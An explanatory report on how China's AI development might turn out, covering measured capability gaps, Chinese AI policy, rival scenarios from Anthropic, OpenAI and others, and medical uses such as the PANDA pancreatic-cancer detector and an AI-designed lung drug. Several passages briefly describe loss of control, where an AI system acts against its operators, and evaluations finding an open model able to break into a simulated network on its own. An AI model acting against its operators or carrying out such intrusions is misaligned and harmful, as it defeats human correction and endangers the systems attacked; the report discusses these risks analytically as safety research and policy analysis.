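# Best and worst cases for China's AI development, and what they mean for global safety and stability

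## The question, and where Chinese AI stands

Companies in China and the United States build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Hospitals and government offices in China use Chinese systems, as do a number of companies abroad, so how China develops and uses AI affects people far outside its borders. People who study China's AI development disagree widely about how well or badly it could turn out.

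In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Allan Dafoe (2018) described both the possible benefits and the dangers of AI. He hoped for progress in medicine, energy, education, transport and science, for economic growth and for a healthier environment. The dangers he listed included job losses, inequality, a world market with only a few sellers, stronger totalitarian rule, sudden shifts in national power, and a race to build AI in which developers sacrifice safety. He also feared that AI could undermine strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis.

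He then described four ways the harm could become catastrophic. Rulers could use lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors to make their power nearly impossible to remove. Great powers could go to war by accident, or start a war to prevent a rival from pulling ahead. Developers could build superhuman systems that do not share human values, which might end in loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Finally, competition could force people to give up things they value, because keeping them would put them at a disadvantage against rivals who did not. Dafoe gave more space to dangers than to benefits because, he explained, dangers often need earlier attention and markets are less likely to deal with them. He did not claim that the dangers were more likely than the benefits.

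Dafoe wrote about AI in general, but the risks and benefits he lists are more specific in China's case. The worry about totalitarianism concerns a state that one party already governs, and the worry about strategic instability concerns two particular nuclear powers. As for the benefits, China has a national programme for spreading AI and gives away many of its models.

A best or worst case is a scenario, a conditional story (if this happens, that follows) rather than a forecast. Its value depends on how well its steps connect. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a one-in-three chance of happening, however plausible each step sounds. Scenarios are still useful. According to an essay on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Dafoe worked, H. G. Wells imagined atomic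 bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But Wells could not have foreseen the bargaining of 1945 and 1946, on which the actual attempt at control depended.

Good and bad outcomes can also arrive together. A Chinese model that anyone can download may help both a poorly funded clinic and an unskilled criminal. The same essay gives the example of the combustion engine, which led to suburbs, bombers and climate change. No single person's malice or carelessness explains these effects, so the essay calls such dangers structural, to distinguish them from misuse and accidents.

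### The developers and their open models

DeepSeek, a start-up connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, made Chinese AI famous in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the company claimed that training had cost just $6 million, and the American chip designer NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Two other start-ups, Moonshot and Z.ai, now compete with DeepSeek to be China's top AI developer. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion, which suggests that investors expect it to grow a lot.

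The older technology groups have more money and more users. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, develops the Qwen models. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also build their own models. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, matters most for its AI chips, which Chinese developers can use in place of American ones. They need an alternative because US and allied export controls limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

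Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three leading American ones. That breadth makes it hard to stop China's industry by weakening one firm. However, 80,000 Hours estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

One reason for the low earnings is that most of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The owner of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access. Open models gain users quickly, including in the United States. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), the Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American companies that run Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco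 start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 when it moved most of its work to a model from MiniMax, a Shanghai developer. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost didn't matter.

Not all Chinese models are open. A table published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as open without restriction. Openness is a commercial choice that each company can reverse for its next model, though it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

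### How far behind the best American models

The American capability lead is the time between the release of a Chinese model and that of an earlier American model that did about as well on the same tests. Evaluators usually express it in months. The comparison usually involves frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and leaves out unreleased models. The result also depends a good deal on the choice of tests.

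Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This compares open models with closed ones, but it is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States because the strongest open models are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind had released five months earlier. Individual scores are very uncertain, though, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159.

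The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures something narrower, the ability to attack computer systems. This is a safety evaluation, a test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 separate hacking problems and on attacks against simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on the separate problems and from just under seven months earlier in the networks. In 2025 AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

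Newer figures are somewhat larger. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so we can't conclude from their figures that the gap widened over the summer. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

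The largest measured gap comes from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI used a method borrowed from school examinations, which assigns every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then chose the values that best fit the results from 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only about two months.

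Much of that disagreement comes from whether the tests are public. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 96. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and scores on old tests are already so close to the maximum that large gaps cannot show. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* likewise finds that public benchmarks understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that open models may look weaker than they are because the outside companies that host them run them badly.

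This helps in interpreting the more optimistic claims from and about China. In October 2026 the state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A difference of a few per cent is compatible with a lag of many months if both models are close to full marks. El Financiero's article says Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model in July at a fraction of the cost. In the magazine's trial, seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the trial could not rank the models by ability. It did show a difference in price, with Kimi K3 costing $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 costing $48.99.

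The same model fell behind its rivals on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit a known browser flaw, it never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. Yet it completed the entire network attack in one run out of ten, so a model slated for open release could already break into a small, poorly defended network by itself.

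A lag of four to eight months is consistent with the independent measurements, and 80,000 Hours puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. It is harder to say whether the lag will grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months in late November, but this is a conjecture based on export controls, the state of the chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities).

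### Who decides, and what AI Plus is for

The Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, but several other groups determine the results. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced the process in a 2025 paper. Ministries compete to turn the leadership's signals into rules and budgets. The Ministry of Science and Technology led after the national AI plan of 2017, and the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, took over around 2020. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, gained influence after 2022, when growth was weak and ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese developers were. Provinces and cities offer subsidies and publish their own targets. Liaoning, in the industrial north-east, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

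Private firms build the models and have some say in the rules. When the Cyberspace Administration proposed very strict requirements for generative AI in April 2023, scholars and companies pushed back, and the final version that July was milder. The state also influences the firms. After DeepSeek's success, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports.

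Carnegie sees a cycle in this history, in which China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. The pattern has been little help in predicting policy since early 2025, because Chinese AI looks strong while the wider economy does not. Still, it suggests that Beijing's beliefs about the capability gap can influence policy as much as the gap itself.

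AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. In mid-2025 Carnegie described it as still closer to a rallying cry than a plan, though doctors were already using DeepSeek's models to help with treatment plans and officials were using them to search for missing people. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set dates for the programme in guidelines covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. New-generation smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and similar applications are to reach an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage, which the guidelines call an intelligent economy and an intelligent society.

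These are ambitions, and Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that foreign observers of Chinese AI often mistake ambitions for achievements. A high adoption rate could also mean anything from a hospital that has reorganised its diagnosis around AI to a phone with an assistant that its owner never opens. Money is another obstacle, since many local governments carry heavy debts and investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025. Open-weight models ease that problem. No province could afford to train a frontier model, which takes enormous compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI), but it can download an open-weight model and adapt it to its own clinics or factories for far less.

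## What different authors call the best and the worst case

American companies, academics and Chinese writers have described how the contest over AI might turn out. They often picture the same future but disagree about whether it is good. For instance, the spread of cheap Chinese models through Africa, Asia and Latin America is part of a defeat in one account and China's best route to success in another. To compare the accounts, we need to know what each author assumes and whose gains and losses they count.

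### A large American lead, or near parity

In May 2026 the American developer Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, and the policies it asks for would hold those competitors back.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) bases its argument on compute. Models have become more capable as developers have used more of it, and American and allied companies make the best chips. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have kept close anyway by smuggling chips, renting them in South-East Asian data centres (US law restricts chip sales but not remote access) and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If Washington stopped all three, Anthropic believes the American lead in capability could grow to between 12 and 24 months. The lead would then keep growing, because developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI, so the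 side with more compute and better models improves faster.

In the best case, American models have become what Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and China will not match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this lead to write the rules for AI. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". The lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing in talks on AI and trade. Other countries prefer to side with the leader, which enlarges the market for American AI and extends the lead.

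In the worst case, Washington leaves the routes open or relaxes its export controls. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but the AI Plus programme quickly puts them to use in the economy and the armed forces. Chinese military hackers get into important infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer models that are cheaper and good enough. Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on these data centres and models.

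Independent evaluators measure a gap of roughly a few months today, so in Anthropic's worst case the capability lead stays about the same as it is now. The scenario is dangerous because it also assumes that models will be far more powerful in 2028 than they are now. If progress is slower, near parity in 2028 would look much like near parity in 2026. Anthropic's short introduction to the paper describes China overtaking the United States, but the scenario itself does not.

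Anthropic wants a wide American lead for two main reasons. It trusts elected governments more than the Communist Party to decide how people use such powerful systems. It also expects companies in a close race to release models sooner and take fewer precautions. It supports talks on safety with Chinese experts, but thinks they will be most productive while the United States is well ahead. Anthropic says its concern is with authoritarian governments and that it respects the Chinese people. Its best case has a drawback for American start-ups such as Polsia, which saves money by using a Chinese model and would probably have to pay American prices again.

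Think tank researchers, as well as companies, make the case for a democratic lead. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

Still, companies have done a lot to promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing that race to 2017, when Beijing said it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Donald Trump that America must win "the AI War". Some of these people may well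 believe what they say, as the article acknowledges, while others want government contracts or lighter regulation.

The companies' interests also differ. In July 2026 NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others, but not Anthropic, signed an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early. In Huxiu's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* ("Three projections of the future of the Chinese and American AI industries", 2026), the Chinese commentator Dong Jielin points out that NVIDIA sells more chips when models spread freely, while companies that charge for closed models have a reason to stress the dangers of open ones. Dong adds that these commercial interests do not make the safety concerns false.

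### When the better model does not win

OpenAI, which also competes with Chinese developers, has published four scenarios. Sam Brannen of its Intelligence & Investigations team signed the text, and Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning* looks about two years ahead. The scenarios depend on compute and on adoption. DataFunTalk, in *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, describes the original diagram, a square whose horizontal axis shows how much compute the United States has relative to others and whose vertical axis shows how widely American AI has spread. Each corner has a name:

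- America's AI Century (much compute, wide adoption): the United States solves its problems with power supply and building permits, and opens a commanding lead.
- The US Standard (less compute, wide adoption): American construction slows and China gains compute, but Chinese models lag and most countries choose American companies because they trust them.
- China's AI+ World (much compute, narrow adoption): the United States keeps building, but China gains customers through low prices, models adapted to their needs and deployment on a large scale.
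- Global AI with Chinese Characteristics (less compute, narrow adoption): looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown put China ahead in models, chips and adoption.

DataFunTalk counts two of the four scenarios in OpenAI's diagram as Chinese victories. Adoption of American AI is narrow in both of these and wide in the two American victories. Compute affects how complete the victory is, but not who wins. This is partly because OpenAI treats a large share of the world's users as part of winning. Anthropic instead calls the intelligence of the models the most important part of the competition, though it concedes that China could make up for weaker models if it adopted them faster and sold them cheaply abroad.

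OpenAI considers continued American leadership a good result and concludes that the United States has a clear path to it. Its four scenarios describe market share and industrial strength, and none mentions an accident, a war or a loss of control. A reader could not use them to judge whether the world would be safer in one than in another.

China's AI+ World closely resembles Anthropic's worst case. In both, American models are somewhat better, but Chinese ones spread because they are cheap and adaptable. An anonymous blog that reproduces *AI Global Scenario-Planning* with a commentary "from a Chinese strategic perspective" treats the same future as China's soundest bet. The commentary argues that China can supply the AI that billions of people in Asia, Africa and Latin America use every day without having the best model, and that buyers there will care more about price and availability than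 about ideology. The blogger guesses, with no method, that this future has a 40 per cent chance, against 25 per cent for America's AI Century, 20 per cent for full Chinese leadership and 15 per cent for the US Standard. The commentary also lists a growing working-age population among China's strengths, though that population has been shrinking for years.

Chinese companies might not profit from such a world. Huxiu reports that Chinese open models account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but less than 4 per cent of what users spend on Vercel, an American platform for building software. Developers pay for the training, while much of the money goes to sellers of chips, cloud services and the software built around a model. The price of AI at the level of GPT-4 has fallen about a hundredfold in three years. Dong expects that, unless there is a breakthrough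 by the end of 2028, developers without steady income or backing may go bankrupt or merge.

### Why a lead might itself be the danger

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reject the idea that the United States should race to win. They are concerned with AI more advanced than today's: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than that. They accept that such systems could do great good by bringing economic growth, which could ease conflicts over scarce resources, and by helping governments check that others keep to arms-control agreements.

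A race, however, brings three dangers. The first is that the United States might lose it. Here they cite Paul Triolo, who foresees "no winners, many losers" in his 2025 essay in the Cairo Review of Global Affairs, *A costly illusion of control*. The other two are among the catastrophes that Dafoe described: a war to stop a rival from pulling ahead and, if developers hurry, a loss of control that might end in human extinction.

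The danger of war is a problem for Anthropic's best case, because an American lead of one to two years that keeps growing could frighten Beijing. Anthropic expects the lead to deter aggression and encourage Beijing to cooperate, but does not discuss whether Chinese leaders could accept falling further behind, or what happens if they can't. Rendall and colleagues do not claim that war would be the likely response. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack very risky, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is almost here. But if Beijing did take it seriously, a large American lead could make for a more dangerous crisis over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips.

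People who want a lead also argue that it could improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country with a "healthy lead" could give up part of it to do extra safety work, and could then negotiate international safety rules from a strong position. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan would require China to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. The US government would also have to want safety rules, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration's aim of global AI dominance. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator come to power in the United States. Aschenbrenner is right that a country that is ahead has more time, but it might not use that time for safety.

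The two papers also give different dates for advanced AI. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but note that estimated timelines have since become much shorter. The sooner the decisive systems arrive, the more a one-year lead matters and the less useful slow international negotiations are.

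Much also depends on whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be, at least in public. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders do not talk as though they mean to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the two sources are not independent.

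Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* supports a milder version of the claim. It says Chinese developers are racing along other lines of progress, partly because of limits on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. That fits the AI Plus targets, which are about adoption and don't mention superintelligence. But a government with little interest in superintelligence would behave in much the same way as one that wants to pursue it and lacks the chips, and only the second would change course if it obtained more. Public behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what Beijing would do with more compute. Rendall and colleagues make the related point that China may start to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing against it.

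For Rendall and colleagues, the best case is a world in which the United States and China work together on making AI safe, even if they compete elsewhere. They doubt that a ban on superintelligence could hold for long, because better algorithms may eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. They consider shared research easier, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As a first step, they adopt Triolo's suggestion of bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

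Anthropic also wants such talks, but it would build the lead first and negotiate from it. Rendall and colleagues fear that building the lead would make negotiation harder.

### What Chinese authors hope for

Cooperation is also central to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, which organises China's annual internet summit in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, again, Ó hÉigeartaigh led the programme that produced it. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed, as did academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but the writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the Conference itself. The report is best read as a Chinese position that some foreign experts helped to shape.

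The report's good outcome is a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at the centre. Developers and governments would share information about new capabilities and safety incidents. Countries would regularly test the most advanced models together and accept each other's test results for high-risk uses. Poorer countries would have a say in the rules and equal access to the technology. The report draws on existing arrangements, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, the UN climate panel's scientific assessments and the World Health Organization's epidemic reporting. It warns against simply copying them, since AI changes faster and affects more parts of life.

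The bad outcome is fragmentation, in which countries cut their technological ties and write incompatible rules, so nobody can respond properly to risks that cross borders. The report blames this partly on "some countries" that seek an advantage through export controls. It argues that the controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. China, the main target of such controls, would benefit if they ended, and Anthropic would benefit if they became stricter.

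The plan also has a practical weakness, which the report itself describes. International negotiations usually take years, while AI systems change from month to month. If Anthropic is right about 2028, a full UN system would arrive too late. Joint tests and incident reporting could begin sooner, because a few governments could agree on them without waiting for the rest.

Dong's essay considers what ordinary people get from AI, which most of the other accounts leave out. Huxiu scores results separately for companies, states and individuals, and a result that is good for one can be bad for another. Dong expects the United States to do better at turning AI into company profits and individual ability, and China to do better at industrial scale and state power. Neither kind of success guarantees people higher incomes, more choice or more dignity. A stronger Chinese state might give its citizens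 better services or leave them with fewer choices. The same question applies to Anthropic's best case, in which American companies earn most of the money and American workers may or may not share it.

The table below compares the main accounts. Anthropic's best case centers on a growing American lead, while Rendall and colleagues think that trying to gain one could cause a war.

| Author | Best case | Worst case | Deciding factor |
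|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US leads by 12 to 24 months and democracies set the rules | Chinese models stay a few months behind and spread widely | Access to chips and American models |
| Brannen, for OpenAI | US leads in compute and adoption | China leads in models, chips and adoption | Compute and, above all, adoption |
| Rendall and colleagues | No race, and shared work on safety | A race ends in war or loss of control | Whether the two countries race |
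| World Internet Conference | UN-centred system with equal access | Separate blocs with incompatible rules | Willingness to cooperate |
| Dong, in Huxiu | Ordinary people gain income, choice and dignity | Companies or states win and individuals pay | Who receives the gains and bears the risks |

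## How AI could improve medicine in China and abroad

Most people who write about the contest over AI would count better health as a gain, whichever country is ahead. Chinese hospitals and developers use AI to look for cancer in scans ordered for other reasons and to design drugs, and they give doctors language models to consult. Any of these models can do well in tests and still not help patients. An early diagnosis helps only if treatment follows and works, a promising drug may fail in a large trial, and a doctor may believe a model's wrong answer.

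### Looking for cancer in ordinary scans

Pancreatic cancer rarely causes symptoms until it has spread, and only about one patient in ten survives for five years. Doctors usually look for it with a contrast CT scan, a detailed X-ray taken after injecting a dye that makes tumours stand out. The dye can cause bad reactions and the scan uses more radiation than one without dye, so it is a poor way to check healthy people. Scans without dye are cheaper and much more common, but radiologists long thought it impossible to identify pancreatic cancer on them.

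DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, helped build PANDA, a system that tries to do this. Its developers needed training examples, but nobody could mark tumours on scans where they were so hard to see. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts outlined each tumour on a patient's contrast scan and software copied the outline onto the same patient's scan without dye. The training set came from 3,208 patients at one Shanghai institute. PANDA first finds the pancreas, then looks for a lesion (an abnormal area), and finally classifies any lesion as the most common pancreatic cancer or one of seven other types.

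Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. In a test on 291 patients, PANDA's sensitivity for cancer was 34 percentage points higher than the average of 33 radiologists who read the same scans. This comparison somewhat favors PANDA, because radiologists do not normally diagnose pancreatic cancer from scans without dye. But PANDA's sensitivity was also 13 points higher than that of 15 specialists who had scans with dye.

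The most realistic test, on the records of 20,530 consecutive patients, produced the figures that Chinese newspapers usually quote, a sensitivity of 92.9 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. Both figures cover pancreatic lesions of any kind, not just cancer. The specificity reached 99.9 per cent only after the researchers retrained the system on its mistakes and excluded false alarms in patients who turned out to have other diseases in or near the pancreas.

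The clearest results for cancer alone come from the first 16,420 of these patients, 44 of whom had cancer. PANDA flagged 95.5 per cent of the cancers, and 56 per cent of its cancer alarms were correct. However, cancer was about 20 times as common among these patients as among adults in general, whose rate the paper gives as 13 per 100,000. When a disease is that rare, even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

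Suppose hospitals scan 100,000 adults, of whom 13 have pancreatic cancer. Cao and colleagues estimate that PANDA would flag 11 of the 13 and miss two. At a specificity of 99.9 per cent, it would also wrongly flag one in a thousand of the other 99,987 people, or about 100. About 11 of its 111 alarms, or 10 per cent, would therefore be correct. The table shows how much this share depends on specificity. The middle row uses the specificity figure for cancer before the researchers excluded any false alarms.

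| Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 11 | 100 | 10% |
| 99.8% | 11 | 200 | 5% |
| 99% | 11 | 1,000 | 1% |

A ten per cent rate of cancer among flagged patients is more than twice the 4.4 per cent that Cao and colleagues cite for mammograms, which American health authorities recommend. Cao and colleagues also estimate that follow-up tests for ten flagged patients, roughly the number needed to confirm one cancer, would cost between $1,264 and $1,685 in Shanghai.

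PANDA would still produce many false alarms if China used it everywhere. Chinese hospitals and check-up centres perform more than 100 million CT scans without dye each year, according to Chen Ran's *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* ("Alibaba DAMO Academy's medical AI: ten years to piece together one picture", 2026), an article for the business outlet LatePost. If all of them covered the pancreas, a specificity of 99.9 per cent would mean about 100,000 false alarms a year. DAMO also wants to check each scan for cancers of the stomach, bowel and oesophagus, and every extra check would add more false alarms.

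### What PANDA has done in hospitals

In November 2024 the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, in eastern China, began running PANDA on scans its doctors had ordered for other reasons. Wang reported the results for the New York Times in January 2026, in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*. PANDA had produced about 1,400 alerts from more than 180,000 scans. Doctors decided that about 300 needed follow-up and found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. One patient, a retired bricklayer, had come in for a diabetes check-up and had no symptoms.

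So about one alert in 60 led to a cancer diagnosis, far fewer than the one in ten that Cao and colleagues predicted. The figures aren't quite comparable, because some of the alerts were for other diseases, such as an inflamed pancreas. Among the 300 cases that doctors chose to follow up, about 8 per cent were cancer, which is close to the prediction. PANDA seems to work well in Ningbo partly because specialists sort through its alerts, and a small rural hospital may not have such specialists.

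Xia Ying's *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* ("The AI doctor's age of general practice has arrived", 2026), in a Hangzhou newspaper, reports that by early August 2026 the hospital had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early. The number of scans had grown by about a third since Wang's report, but the number of cancers had more than tripled. Xia does not explain why, which makes this count harder to interpret than Wang's. It may include cancers that doctors would have found anyway.

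Outside experts have mixed views. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have gone through fear and expensive, invasive tests only to learn that they were healthy. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, said that good radiologists should have spotted some of the tumours in the 2023 study without AI, but that PANDA could be a useful backstop where specialists are scarce. The study supports her second point, since some trainee radiologists recognised only 17 to 35 per cent of the cancers and improved a lot with PANDA's help. The Ningbo hospital also lacks the staff to contact every patient who needs follow-up, and its old computers sometimes freeze when doctors open the program.

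It is also unclear whether PANDA helps people live longer. Xia reports that in a Shanghai trial 90 per cent of patients in the screened group were alive a year later, compared with 49 per cent in the control group, but does not say how many patients took part. Survival figures like these can make screening look more effective than it is. If two people have cancer that will kill them at 70 regardless of treatment, and one is diagnosed at 67 and the other at 69, the first appears to survive three times as long. Screening also tends to catch slow-growing tumours, because they stay in the body longer before they cause symptoms.

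Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to be screened or not and comparing deaths in the two groups. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, found no study showing that AI analysis of scans had led to earlier diagnosis, more operations or longer survival. The registry entry *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model* (2024) describes a trial that randomly assigns radiologists to work with or without PANDA's results, and Veeva's listing under the same title gives 82,536 participants. The trial should show whether radiologists find more cancers with PANDA, but finding more might not lower the death rate. Changhai Hospital in Shanghai plans to follow 400,000 people in another study, according to the trial directory DecenTrialz, but that study is observational.

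Regulators have not settled the question either. In April 2025 Alibaba announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had named PANDA a "breakthrough device". This designation speeds up the FDA's review, according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba's AI cancer detection tool clears FDA hurdle for faster approval process*, but it does not mean that the FDA has approved the system.

The benefit may be easier to show in emergencies. DAMO's iAorta checks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery that is easy to mistake for back pain or a stomach problem. Chen reports that iAorta cut the share of cases that doctors missed at first from 48.8 to 4.8 per cent, and the average time to diagnosis from 4.3 hours to 1.7. If independent studies confirmed these numbers, the case for iAorta would be stronger than the one for PANDA, because aortic dissection can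 kill within hours.

### A drug that AI helped to design

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a lung-scarring disease of unknown cause that kills many patients. Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is meant to slow the scarring. It blocks TNIK, a protein that passes on signals that cause cells to make scar tissue.

According to the developers' own 2024 paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, a predictive AI system identified TNIK as a protein worth blocking, and a generative one then designed a molecule to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* adds that the generative system worked from the known structure of part of TNIK, proposing molecules that would bond to that part and fill a deep pocket beside it.

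The developers needed about 18 months to go from the target to a molecule ready for the safety studies that come before human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time at three to five years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the 18 months and a reported cost of about $150,000 are the industry's own figures. Even if those figures are right, AI has shortened only the early part of the process. Trials in people still take years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

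Rentosertib passed a first safety trial in 78 healthy people. A phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, then enrolled 71 people with the disease in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to take 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, 60 milligrams once a day or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. Patients kept taking their usual medicines. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025.

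The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The difference, almost 119 millilitres, is well above the 80 or so that *TechBio 3.0* gives as the smallest change that matters to patients.

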